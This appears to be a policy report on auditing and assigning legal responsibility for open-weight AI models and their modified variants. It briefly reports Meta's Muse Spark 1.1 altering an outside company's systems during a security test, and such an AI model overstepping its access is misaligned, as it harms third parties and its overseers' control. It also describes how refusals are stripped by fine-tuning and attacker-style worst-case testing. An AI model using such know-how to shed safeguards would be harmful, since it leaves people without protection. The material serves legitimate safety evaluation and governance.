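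Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" that would list the models that influenced a new model, explain how the developer trained its safety behaviour, and report how it behaved under realistic attempts at misuse. Developers would write their own cards and have a reason to leave out bad results. Chae and colleagues reply that selective disclosure is harder to sustain when the card, the use policy and the licence must be consistent. This is a weak safeguard, since all three could omit the same failure. The researchers' other suggestion, checks by outside auditors and hosting sites, would be more effective.

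### The steps of an audit

An audit of an open-weight release that other people can rely on has five steps:

1. Identify the exact files, with a hash for each.
2. Define the system under test, including the weights, the agent program, its tools and settings, and any external filters.
3. Test that system.
4. Test versions modified in the ways an attacker or an ordinary user might modify them.
5. State which later changes void the result.

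Versions of a model are easy to confuse. OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The company's main study of how attackers might modify it used a near-final version, while the results in the model card are for the released one, so the two sets of numbers aren't exactly comparable. Compression can cause similar confusion, because a user's smaller copy may have the same name as the original but different weights.

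A model's settings can affect audit results as much as its files do. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes low, medium and high reasoning levels, which the deployer selects with a line of text. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, gpt-oss-120b scored 50.4% at the low level and 92.5% at the high level, both without tools. An auditor who tested only the low level would badly underestimate what the same model can do.

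An auditor who tests a model with an external filter should also report the results without it, because anyone who runs the model can switch the filter off. OpenAI called its gpt-oss document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other people would build the systems around the model. It warned that they might need extra safeguards to match the protections in its own products. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says that Z.ai, the company behind the GLM models, can protect its own hosted service but not copies that people run on their own hardware. Mistral has released a separate filter model, Shieldstral, that deployers can add.

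Auditors shouldn't limit their tests to a model's intended use. Cisco, a networking company, tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models in conversation because anyone who downloads them can use them that way, even though OpenAI recommends other models for chat.

### OpenAI's tests of modified versions

An auditor of an open-weight model needs to know what it can do when it no longer refuses harmful requests, as well as how often the released version refuses them. Developers have often used the released version's refusal rate to estimate the model's danger. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports Financial Times tests from May 2026 which showed that people can remove such safeguards quickly and cheaply.

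In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI staff tried to find out, before gpt-oss-120b was released, how dangerous others could make it. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend at least a million dollars on computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch. Using OpenAI's own training methods, they made a version that almost never refused. They also trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology, with a web browser, and in hacking, with a command line. They didn't publish any of the modified weights.

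Under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" capability in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The researchers compared their versions with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below that level, and with the best open-weight models of the time.

In biology, the released model scored zero on one set of long written questions because it refused to answer them, while the modified version scored higher than human experts. An audit of the released version alone would have recorded no capability on this test. The modified version was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse than o3 on the others. In tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it was about level with o3 on average and 3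 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

The hacking results changed much less. The researchers trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. Its scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero without hints. The model had never refused these tasks, so removing its refusals did not help. Most of its failures were general, such as managing time badly or giving up too early.

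OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified versions didn't reach High in either area. The study also found that other open-weight models already nearly matched gpt-oss on most of the biology tests, so the release would add little risk. Both findings contributed to the decision to publish.

#### How much the study shows

A test like this can only give a lower bound on the worst case. The auditor wants to know the highest score on some dangerous task among all the versions an attacker could make within a given budget, but can only measure the versions the test team made. A better team might make one that scores higher. Wallace and colleagues say that their training dataset was small and their agent programs simple, and that giving the model the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out might have raised its scores further.

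Attackers can also try more than once. The researchers estimated that the model could solve three quarters of the professional-level challenges if it had 367 attempts at each. They thought that needing many attempts would deter someone trying to attack a live system unnoticed, but that a well-funded group might find it practical to use its own machines to search published code for weaknesses this way. The developer of a downloaded model cannot limit the number of attempts.

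The comparison with other open models has the opposite bias. The researchers didn't give those models the same extra training, so they underestimated what an attacker could already do with them. This somewhat strengthens the finding that gpt-oss added little risk. But the researchers also warned that a series of releases, each adding only a little risk, could eventually reach a dangerous level, so a developer should consider absolute risk too.

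METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the study's methods and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine, but METR counts eight. In response, the researchers added training on faulty biology protocols and checked how much the model's refusals affected its scores. OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR didn't assess whether releasing the weights was wise.

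METR's main remaining concern was OpenAI's internal thresholds for High biological capability. OpenAI told METR that it had set them in advance, but didn't say what they were or how it had chosen them. Outsiders can read the scores but can't check whether the thresholds are sensible. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement and removed a reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request, though it says this didn't alter its conclusions.

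It is unclear whether any later open-weight model had a comparable test before release. Casper and colleagues consider tests of modified models necessary but describe open-weight risk management as a field at an early stage. The gpt-oss result can't substitute for tests of later models, because it concerns one model from August 2025 and the best open-weight models are now considerably more capable.

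### Which changes void a result

Ordinary fine-tuning can lead a model to behave harmfully even when no one intends it, according to research cited by Casper and colleagues. Someone who trains a model to write better legal summaries therefore can't assume it will still refuse the requests it refused before.

How much of an earlier audit still applies depends on the type of change:

| Change | What may still apply | What to test again |
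|---|---|---|
| Exact copy with the same hashes | All results for the weights | The rest of the system, if it differs |
| Compressed copy | The rough level of capability | Refusals and any borderline result |
| Fine-tune | Estimates from modified versions, for similar training | Refusals, and the skills the training targeted |
| Merge | Very little, unless the auditor tested all the parents and similar merges | Refusals and capabilities |
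| New tools or a new agent program | Results for the weights without tools | Everything the system does with tools |
| External filter removed | Results obtained without the filter | Everything tested only with the filter |

Tests of modified versions can therefore keep an audit useful for longer. If the auditor spent a large budget trying to make a model dangerous and failed, that is some evidence that variants made with smaller budgets aren't dangerous either. But when one variant is built from another, their budgets add up. METR notes that OpenAI's threat model didn't include a biology start-up that retrained gpt-oss extensively for its own purposes and then published the weights. An attacker who began with the start-up's model would need to do only the remaining work.

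In the invented case, the modifier spent 3×10²⁰ operations removing the laboratory's refusals. If an auditor had already tested versions modified with up to 3×10²¹ operations, the results would be useful for judging the variant. They would be much less useful for judging the merged model, because its other parent could have had far more training than the auditor tried, in subjects the auditor never considered. The company selling access would need to have its own system tested, including any tools and filters it had added. People running the merged model at home could ignore the filters, so only results from tests without filters would apply to their use.

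Audits also become outdated even when nobody changes the weights. A better agent program may let an old model complete tasks that it failed when the auditor tested it, so the audit report should give the test date and describe the agent program used.

### Who tests open-weight models

Government bodies have tested some open-weight models. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the UK's AI Security Institute evaluated GLM-5.2. Researchers at Canada's University of Waterloo and the nonprofit FAR.AI tested 21 popular open-weight language models. The university's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reports that the researchers could defeat the built-in safeguards of all 21.

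The US government's new programme for testing AI models before release doesn't cover open models. President Trump signed an executive order in early June 2026 calling for a testing framework, and officials presented the framework to AI companies on 4 August. According to unnamed people briefed on the meetings, cited in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. The framework also states that nothing in it should restrict open models once developers have released them.

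The White House's AI framework excludes American open models as well as Chinese ones. An AI specialist at a lobbying firm said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was "never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", since it depends on developers volunteering their models. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House has no plans to publish the framework, so its exact wording is hard to check. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) adds that only participating companies will receive the details.

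The exclusion may not be permanent. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, reported that officials told companies at the same meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models. In the meantime, the government can download published weights and test them without anyone's cooperation. But it loses the chance to find a danger while the developer can still decide not to publish, which is when testing an open model is most useful.

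MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that open models can misbehave in the same ways as closed ones. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 altered an outside company's systems during a misconfigured security test, and Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason why a plan to publish its weights should exempt a model from testing.

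Opponents say such a review would be pointless because criminals would use a modified version without the safeguards the government had checked. MacCarthy replies that people can remove safeguards from closed models too, through distillation or fine-tuning, and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out. His reply justifies having safeguards, but it doesn't show that testing the released version would reveal much about modified ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss study suggests a better answer, which is to review modified versions too.

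### Reproducible builds in place of copyleft

All these tests examine a finished model, so they can't confirm how the developer made it. Hatta proposes addressing that gap with reproducible builds. He argues that copyleft was valuable because it gave users source code from which they could rebuild the program they were running. AI models break this link between source code and program, and reproducible builds are meant to restore it.

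In ordinary software, a build is reproducible if anyone using the same source code and tools gets a bit-for-bit identical program. Projects such as Debian, a version of Linux, use this to detect tampering. If a hacked server adds malicious code while compiling a program, its output won't match the copies other people build. For a model, the equivalent would be repeating the training and getting the same weights.

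Hatta sets out seven requirements for AGI, which he defines as a system capable of recursive self-improvement or self-replication:

1. *Complete inputs.* The developer lists everything that determines the result, including the exact training data, code, settings and starting weights.
2. *Deterministic training.* The same inputs give the same weights. Where this isn't feasible, the developer states how much difference is acceptable and how to test for it.
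3. *Known tools and hardware.* The developer specifies the software and chips, or supplies software that removes the differences between them.
4. *Third-party checks.* Independent bodies repeat the training, or at least run the model, and publish hashes of the results.
5. *A log of self-improvement.* The system's record includes every intermediate version, every change it makes to its training code, and all the data it generates for itself.
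6. *Recursive verifiability.* Every version the system makes of itself must also be reproducible and open to audit.
7. *Affordability.* The requirements must be cheap enough for people to follow.

The first requirement goes beyond the Open Source AI Definition by including all the training data, because training on similar data won't produce identical weights. Many developers don't have the right to publish all their training data.

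#### The cost of getting the same answer twice

Even a finished model can give different answers to the same question when all deliberate randomness is turned off. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. With three significant digits, for example, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each small addition rounds away, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A busy server processes requests in batches of varying size, and the batch size affects the order of addition. The resulting tiny differences can change a word in the answer, which can then change all the text after it.

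Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, published replacement routines in September 2025 that keep the order of calculations the same whatever the batch size. With them, Qwen3-8B gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs. According to Hatta, the routines reduce throughput, the amount of work a server completes in a given time, by about 61.5%. The developers of SGLang, a program for running models, later cut the loss to about 34.35%. Another project, LLM-42, enforces identical results only for requests that need them, so the slowdown depends on how many such requests there are. An auditor who wants to repeat a test exactly could accept any of these slowdowns, but a company serving millions of customers might not.

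Training is harder to repeat. Hatta cites a 2022 study that exactly reproduced seven deep-learning models. But results can still vary between types of chip, and few organisations could afford to train a large model twice. He sees this as an engineering problem that people can solve gradually.

#### Systems that change themselves

Hatta doesn't claim the same for a system that rewrites itself. His fifth requirement, which is demanding but fairly clear, is that the system add each change to a cryptographically signed log that nobody could edit afterwards, like the public logs of websites' security certificates. The log would be complete only if the system couldn't change itself without recording the change, and someone running a fork could turn the logging off.

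The sixth requirement works like a proof by induction. If the first version is reproducible and every permitted change preserves reproducibility, then all later versions are reproducible too. Nobody knows how to guarantee that a change will preserve reproducibility when the system itself designs the change and could also alter the process that checks it. Hatta connects this to long-standing problems in AI safety theory, such as how an agent can trust a successor that it builds. He calls the requirement a research target and doubts that any AGI design proposed so far meets it. He considers this the part closest to copyleft, because each version would pass the property on to the next.

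Reproducing a model under Hatta's requirements can prove which data and code produced it, but not that the model is safe, because a model trained on poisoned data would reproduce just as faithfully. Auditors could look for the poison in the training data, but they might have to search billions of documents and would still need to test how the model behaves. Someone would also have to make developers comply, since a technical practice doesn't bind them the way a licence does. Hatta suggests starting with AGI systems used in government procurement, defence and safety-critical medicine, which would have to meet the first four requirements immediately and the next two as the technology matures.

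If only the largest companies can afford reproducible training, the requirements could strengthen their hold on AI, which openness was supposed to weaken. Hatta relies on the seventh requirement to answer this objection. He would start with small, specialised models, scale the duties to a model's size and purpose, let checkers reproduce only samples of the training, and have a neutral consortium run the checks. This would help smaller developers, but the largest models, whose dangerous capabilities auditors most need to understand, would be the last to face full checks.

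## Assigning responsibility among developer, modifier, host and deployer

An audit can establish that a variant is dangerous, but once the variant has hurt someone, a court or regulator must also decide who had a duty to prevent the harm. Suppose in the invented case a woman pays the company for access to the merged model and asks it how much of a sedative to give her elderly father. The laboratory's original model would have declined and told her to call a doctor. The merged model suggests a dangerous dose, and her father ends up in hospital.

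Deciding who answers for this takes four steps:

1. Find out who supplied each version of the model, and whether they did it as part of a business.
2. Find out who changed it, what they changed, and whether they knew what the change would do.
3. Find out who was running it at the time, and whether they could have noticed or stopped the harm.
4. List the duties each of them owed, and to whom.

Proof of a model's ancestry helps with the first two steps. The fourth step has no single answer, because someone who owes nothing to a regulator may still have to compensate the father, and the reverse is also possible.

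### What a warranty disclaimer covers

Nearly every open-source licence disclaims liability. People could hardly afford to give software away if every user could sue them over a bug. The MIT licence provides the software "as is", without any warranty, and excludes the authors' liability for any claim or damages. Apache 2.0 has much the same terms but applies them only as far as the law allows, and it gives deliberate and grossly negligent acts as examples of where the law may not allow them.

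Apache 2.0 also lets a redistributor offer its own warranty, as long as it does so in its own name and protects the other contributors from any resulting claims. If the company in the invented case promised its customers that the merged model was safe for medical questions, that promise wouldn't bind the laboratory.

The father never downloaded the model or accepted a licence, so the disclaimers don't stop him from suing for negligence. He would have to show that a defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused his injury. The laboratory could hardly claim that it didn't foresee someone removing the refusals, since doing so is quick, cheap and widely known. It could argue more convincingly that, short of keeping the weights private, it could reasonably have done little to prevent their removal.

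*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) suggests that negligence law may be useful against modifiers, because someone who adapts a model for a particular field can more easily foresee what might go wrong. It also points out that carelessness is hard to prove, because injured people know little about how a model works or who changed it.

Disclaimers have the most effect between businesses. *Unlocking the Weights*, advice to companies from the law firm Cooley, warns that a company running an open-weight model itself may have no promise from the developer to cover its losses if the model's output is harmful or infringes someone's rights. A hosting service may offer such a promise by contract. Neither disclaimers nor such contracts change a company's obligations to regulators.

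### The AI Act's open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever develops it or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above that compute threshold when the guidelines came out, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. The laboratory's model took 3×10²⁴ operations to train, 30 times the threshold.

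A company that uploads its model to a public repository is the provider, and the repository is not. The provider must normally:

- keep technical documentation, including test results, for the authorities
- give information about the model to businesses that build on it
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content
- appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere

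A provider that releases a model as open source is exempt from both kinds of documentation and from appointing a representative. To qualify, it must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. It must still meet the duties on copyright and training content, because publishing weights reveals little about the data.

The reasoning behind the exemption is that a model anyone can download is already transparent. This is only partly true, because the weights don't reveal how the model was trained or how the developer tested it, which the documents no longer required would have described.

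The licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without payment. It may require attribution and require modified versions to carry the same terms. A licence does not qualify if it limits the model to non-commercial use or requires companies above a certain size to obtain an extra licence. The Commission accepts safety terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the terms are proportionate and based on objective criteria. The Commission is more lenient on this point than the Open Source Definition.

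The table applies these criteria to the licences compared earlier. The Commission hasn't ruled on any of them by name in the guidelines, so the results are only probable.

| Licence | Likely to qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| MIT, Apache 2.0, OpenMDW-1.1 | Yes | Free use, with conditions mainly about notices |
| AGPLv3 | Yes | The Commission accepts a duty to pass on the same terms |
| OpenRAIL | Possibly | Depends on whether each forbidden use is a proportionate safety term |
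| Kimi K2 | Unclear | The display duty resembles attribution, but applies only above a size threshold |
| Llama | No | Companies above the user threshold need a separate licence |
| Kimi K3 | No | Large hosting businesses need a separate agreement |
| Devstral 2 | No | Companies above the revenue cap may not use it |

To qualify for the exemption, a model must also be free of charge. The developer may sell optional support, but it loses the exemption if it charges for commercial use or offers the model only on its own paid platform. Developers who restrict their models to protect revenue must therefore provide more documentation than those who use the MIT licence.

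The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has the capabilities that create such risks. The provider of a model with systemic risk must test it, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and cyberattack. An open licence does not reduce these risks, so it does not justify exempting the provider.

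Training compute is a poor guide to which open-weight models belong in this group. Epoch's estimates put DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 below the threshold, although the best open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones in capability. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Until it does, the model's developer may well have no duty under the Act to test how dangerous it is.

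Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 15 million euros, or up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for those with a turnover above 500 million euros. It can also demand information, test models itself, and order measures up to withdrawal of a model. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they placed on the market before 2 August 2025.

The Commission has begun enforcement by asking companies questions. In October 2026 it was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Being questioned doesn't mean that a company has broken a rule. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office has relied mainly on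 technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those fail.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the AI Act, modifying an existing model can produce a new one, but the Act doesn't specify when a modifier takes on a provider's duties. The European Commission says in its guidelines that this happens only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator is whether the modification took more than a third as much computing as training the original model.

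In the invented case, the threshold is one third of 3×10²⁴ operations, or 10²⁴. The modifier used 3×10²⁰ operations to remove the refusals, so they could have repeated the work more than 3,000 times before reaching the threshold.

If a modifier doesn't know how much computing went into the original model and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed figure instead. For a model without systemic risk, the figure is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3×10²². The modifier would still have used only about 1/110 of that amount. For a model with systemic risk, it is a third of 10²⁵.

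A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification and the data used for it. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to have it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on all the testing and security duties.

The amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor proxy for how much more dangerous the modification made it. Williams and colleagues cite research on techniques for improving models after training. Most of these techniques raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training computing would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. A modifier could therefore make a model much more capable while using far less than one third of the original training computing.

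Merging models requires no training, so the indicator is near zero for the third person's model, even if that model can do things that neither parent could. The broader test of "significant change" could still apply, but anyone relying on it would have to prove the change without a numerical measure.

Successive modifications create another gap. Suppose three companies fine-tune a model in turn, each using 30% of the computing that went into the version it started from. The final model has had about 2.2 (1.3³) times the original training, yet no company has crossed the one-third threshold. This assumes that "original model" means the version each company started from, which the guidelines don't settle. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) says it is also unclear whether one company's successive changes count together, and advises companies to keep a running total.

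#### Changes below the threshold

Neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who is responsible for a modified model when the modifier isn't its provider. Orrick interprets this gap as leaving responsibility with the original provider, with a likely exception if the modifier puts the model on the market under their own name. The original provider is supposed to keep its documentation up to date, but modifiers have no duty to tell it what they changed.

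A company selling a closed model could solve this by contract, for instance by requiring customers to report their changes, allow audits and pay any resulting fines. An open-weight developer that added such terms might lose the open-source exemption, because people could no longer modify the model freely. The developer also wouldn't know who most of the modifiers were.

The hypothetical merged model may have no provider under the EU AI Act. The Act covers models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, even if they are free, and the modifier and the third person may be hobbyists. The company sells access to the model but didn't develop it, so it may instead be the provider of the finished AI system, a separate role with separate duties. Many of those duties apply only to high-risk uses, and the EU has postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028.

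Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, a guest post by compliance professionals, note that the one-third figure is only an indicator and that small modifications can change a model's risks. They cite the researchers Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg, who would treat as substantial modifications fine-tuning, distillation and jailbreaking through changes to a model's parameters. On that view, the modifier in the invented case could well be a provider. By contrast, the European Commission says in its *General FAQ* that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and the only trigger it mentions is the one-third figure.

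The rule seems to be unchanged since the Commission published it on 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown (2026) dates the guidelines 18 July 2026, but the year is probably a mistake, since the day and month match. The rule could change because the Commission can revise the guidelines at any time and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. An internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of computing thresholds among the Commission's priorities for 2026.

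Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* describes a new EU ban on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers anyone who places such a system on the market for that purpose or without reasonable safety measures, and anyone who uses one for that purpose. It applies to suppliers regardless of how little computing their modification took. Providers have until 2 December 2026 to comply.

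### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

The one-third rule doesn't affect the father's claim, because the Commission's guidelines cover only the AI Act, not liability law. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive is more useful to him. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers earlier products. An injured person has to prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless.

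The directive treats software, including AI systems and software used through the cloud, as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court can presume a defect or its effect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, if the claimant shows that it is likely. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence. A contract can't exclude this liability towards the injured person, so an "as is" clause is no defence.

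The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. It is unclear how far this exclusion protects publishers of open-weight models. A company may release weights free of charge to attract customers to its paid services, and a court could see that as commercial. The directive also describes free and open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared, and most open-weight models don't fit that description if a model's source includes its training code and data.

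Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then makes it available on the market, counts as a manufacturer. If product safety rules don't set a threshold, a modification is substantial when it meets two conditions:

- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment didn't foresee.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard, or increases the risk.

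Removing a model's refusals clearly increases the risk. It probably also changes the model's performance, though a modifier could argue that the manufacturer foresaw this, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A court might well reject that argument, since anticipating misuse is different from planning for a legitimate alteration. Neither condition depends on the amount of computing used.

If all the events in the invented case happen after 9 December 2026, the exclusion may protect the modifier and the third person, because they posted their versions free of charge. The company can't rely on the exclusion, because it sells access to a product built on their work. According to the directive's recitals, which explain how to read its articles, a manufacturer that builds non-commercial open-source software into a commercial product can be liable for defects in that software, but the people who wrote the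 software are not.

The father's best claim is therefore against the company. The company could try to recover the money from the people upstream, but their licences disclaim liability and two of them may be anonymous. The laboratory, if it counts as a commercial manufacturer, could reply that the defect didn't exist when it released the model.

The directive wouldn't help everyone the merged model might harm. It covers death, injury and damage to private property or data, and only individuals can claim. A business that lost money in a cyberattack would have to rely on national law. Someone who ran the merged model at home might have no commercial supplier to sue except the laboratory, which released its original model with the refusals intact.

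### State laws on frontier models

California's SB 53 has applied to developers of the largest models since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers must publish a report when they release a frontier model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation.

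SB 53 has no exemption for open-weight models. It defines deployment as making a model available to others for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, which covers publishing the weights. However, its cybersecurity provisions require a large developer to describe how it protects its unreleased weights, but not those it has released.

SB 53 counts fine-tuning as well as original training toward a model's computing total, so a lightly modified copy of a frontier model could itself be a frontier model. But a person must have used, or intend to use, the threshold amount of computing themselves to be a frontier developer, so someone who adds 3×10²⁰ operations to another developer's model doesn't qualify. The original developer must report on substantially modified versions that it releases, but SB 53 doesn't require it to report on versions made by others.

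California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required original developers to take reasonable care that neither their models nor most modified copies caused critical harm. Responsibility for a modified copy would have passed to the modifier only if fine-tuning used at least 3×10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Developers of open-weight models objected that they couldn't control what others did with their weights.

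New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too, if the distillation cost more than 5 million dollars in computing. Later amendments rewrote much of the act to follow California's approach, so a developer has to read the amended definitions rather than the 2025 text. Illinois's SB 315 also covers frontier AI, and its effect on a modifier likewise depends on how it defines a frontier model and its developer.

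California's SB 53 wouldn't apply to anyone in the invented case, because the laboratory's model was trained with less than a thirtieth of the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The law is also aimed at catastrophes, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so one injured man would have to rely on ordinary liability law.

### Where the duties should fall

One advantage of regulating original developers is that they are few and have money, expertise and detailed knowledge of their models. Williams and colleagues recommend requiring developers to consider likely modifications when they assess a model's risks. Many other possible duties, such as checking modifiers' identities or monitoring what they do, work only while the developer controls the weights, so the developer of an open-weight model has to take almost all useful measures before release.

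Original developers who had to answer for every variant of their models might forbid modification or stop publishing weights, which would increase the power of the largest companies and make independent safety research harder. A company could also get around rules on training by setting up a subsidiary to do the forbidden fine-tuning.

Modifiers are better placed to know what they changed. In aviation, a company that wants to alter a certified aircraft must show that the altered aircraft is safe, and Williams and colleagues suggest that regulators could require similar evidence for modified models. But there are far more modifiers than aircraft companies, and many are individuals or start-ups that couldn't afford a full safety assessment. Some modifiers also weaken a model's safeguards without realising it.

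Williams and colleagues therefore propose regulating only some modifiers, and only if guidance and rules for original developers prove insufficient. A regulator would first check whether the original model was already regulated. If it was, duties would apply to modifiers who had intentionally or knowingly made significant changes to its safeguards, or who had another reason to believe that their changes could create unacceptable risks. These modifiers would have to register, describe the modification and its intended use, and show that they had kept the risk acceptable.

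This test addresses the modifier's intent, which is what matters, more directly than the one-third rule does. Someone who trains away a model's refusals knows what they are doing, however little computing it takes, while someone who weakens them by accident usually doesn't. In the hypothetical case, though, a regulator using the EU's systemic-risk threshold would never consider intent, because the laboratory's model falls below it. Williams and colleagues chose this limit to avoid regulating variants of unregulated models. To cover strong open-weight models, the limit would need to depend more on capability than on computing.

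The test also depends on finding the modifier, and a person who uploads a dangerous variant under a false name won't register it. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases of modifications causing concrete harm, partly because it is hard to prove that a modification was the cause. Their proposal to collect better evidence before regulating widely is reasonable for ordinary variants but less convincing for the most dangerous capabilities, where the first clear case could be a disaster.

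Deployers are easier to find if they sell something. The company in the invented case has a bank account and customers, and it could have tested the merged model, added a filter, or refused to answer questions about medicine. Cooley advises companies that run open-weight models themselves to handle security, monitoring and safeguards, since the original developer no longer does. Product liability gives such a company a financial reason to follow the advice, and to ask where a model came from before selling access to it. It gives no such reason to people who run models privately, including those who intend to cause harm.

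The platforms that store weights are also few and easy to find, but Williams and colleagues leave the question of regulating them to future work. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a storage host generally isn't liable for illegal material it doesn't know about. A duty to test every upload would be unrealistic for a site the size of Hugging Face, and smaller platforms would find it hardest to afford.

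A more modest duty for these platforms would be to keep records. EU food law requires every business to know who supplied its products and whom it supplied, so that investigators can trace a contaminated ingredient in both directions. A platform could similarly require uploaders to name the models theirs was built from. Xu and colleagues' simulations of mandatory licence declarations suggest that such a rule would achieve little unless it were widely enforced. Even then, a platform couldn't record what people did with the files after downloading them.

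## Getting a security fix into forks

A company that may be liable for harm from an unpatched product has a reason to fix it, but if the product is built on someone else's code, the fix usually has to start with the original project. After someone reports a flaw, the original project's maintainers repair it and publish a notice. The maintainers of each fork then have to merge the repair into their code, and each user has to install the result. A delay at any point leaves people running software with a flaw that attackers can read about.

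OpenClaw, a popular agent program, shows how hard it is to get a security fix into forks. Peter Steinberger, a developer, started it as a weekend project in November 2025. It runs on the user's own machine and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. It can run commands and read files, so an attacker who takes it over can too. According to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), it had about 388,000 stars (users' bookmarks) and 81,000 forks by 26 August 2026.

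Most of those 81,000 forks are plain copies, not independent products. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) found just over 50 derivative projects in the three months after OpenClaw became popular. The best-known early ones were new programs that imitated OpenClaw's design, often in another programming language, rather than modifying its code.

### CVE-2026-25253

The flaw CVE-2026-25253 could let an attacker take over someone's copy of OpenClaw. According to The Hacker News (2026), Mav Levin of the security company depthfirst discovered it, and version 2026.1.29, released on 30 January, fixed it. *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (NVD, 2026), the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, was published on 1 February and lists all versions before 2026.1.29 as affected.

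Other notices took longer. Snyk's *Credential Exposure Affecting openclaw package* (2026), an entry in a database that developers use to check the packages they depend on, dates the disclosure to 30 January but appeared on 4 February. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026) went out the same day. It advised people who had visited untrusted sites while running an old version to replace their passwords and access tokens as well as update, because an attacker could still use a token copied before the update. The project had changed its name twice that week, from Clawdbot to Moltbot and then to OpenClaw, so someone watching for warnings about Clawdbot could have missed this one.

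The upstream fix was quick, but many users didn't install it. SecurityScorecard, a company that rates organisations' security, scanned the internet for OpenClaw control panels that outsiders could reach. The best-supported count of vulnerable copies is 12,812, which SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on 9 February, ten days after the fix. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* gives the same count and attributes the danger to vulnerable software versions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives a total of 40,214 exposed copies on 28,663 internet addresses. If 12,812 of those copies were vulnerable, attackers could take over about 32% of them.

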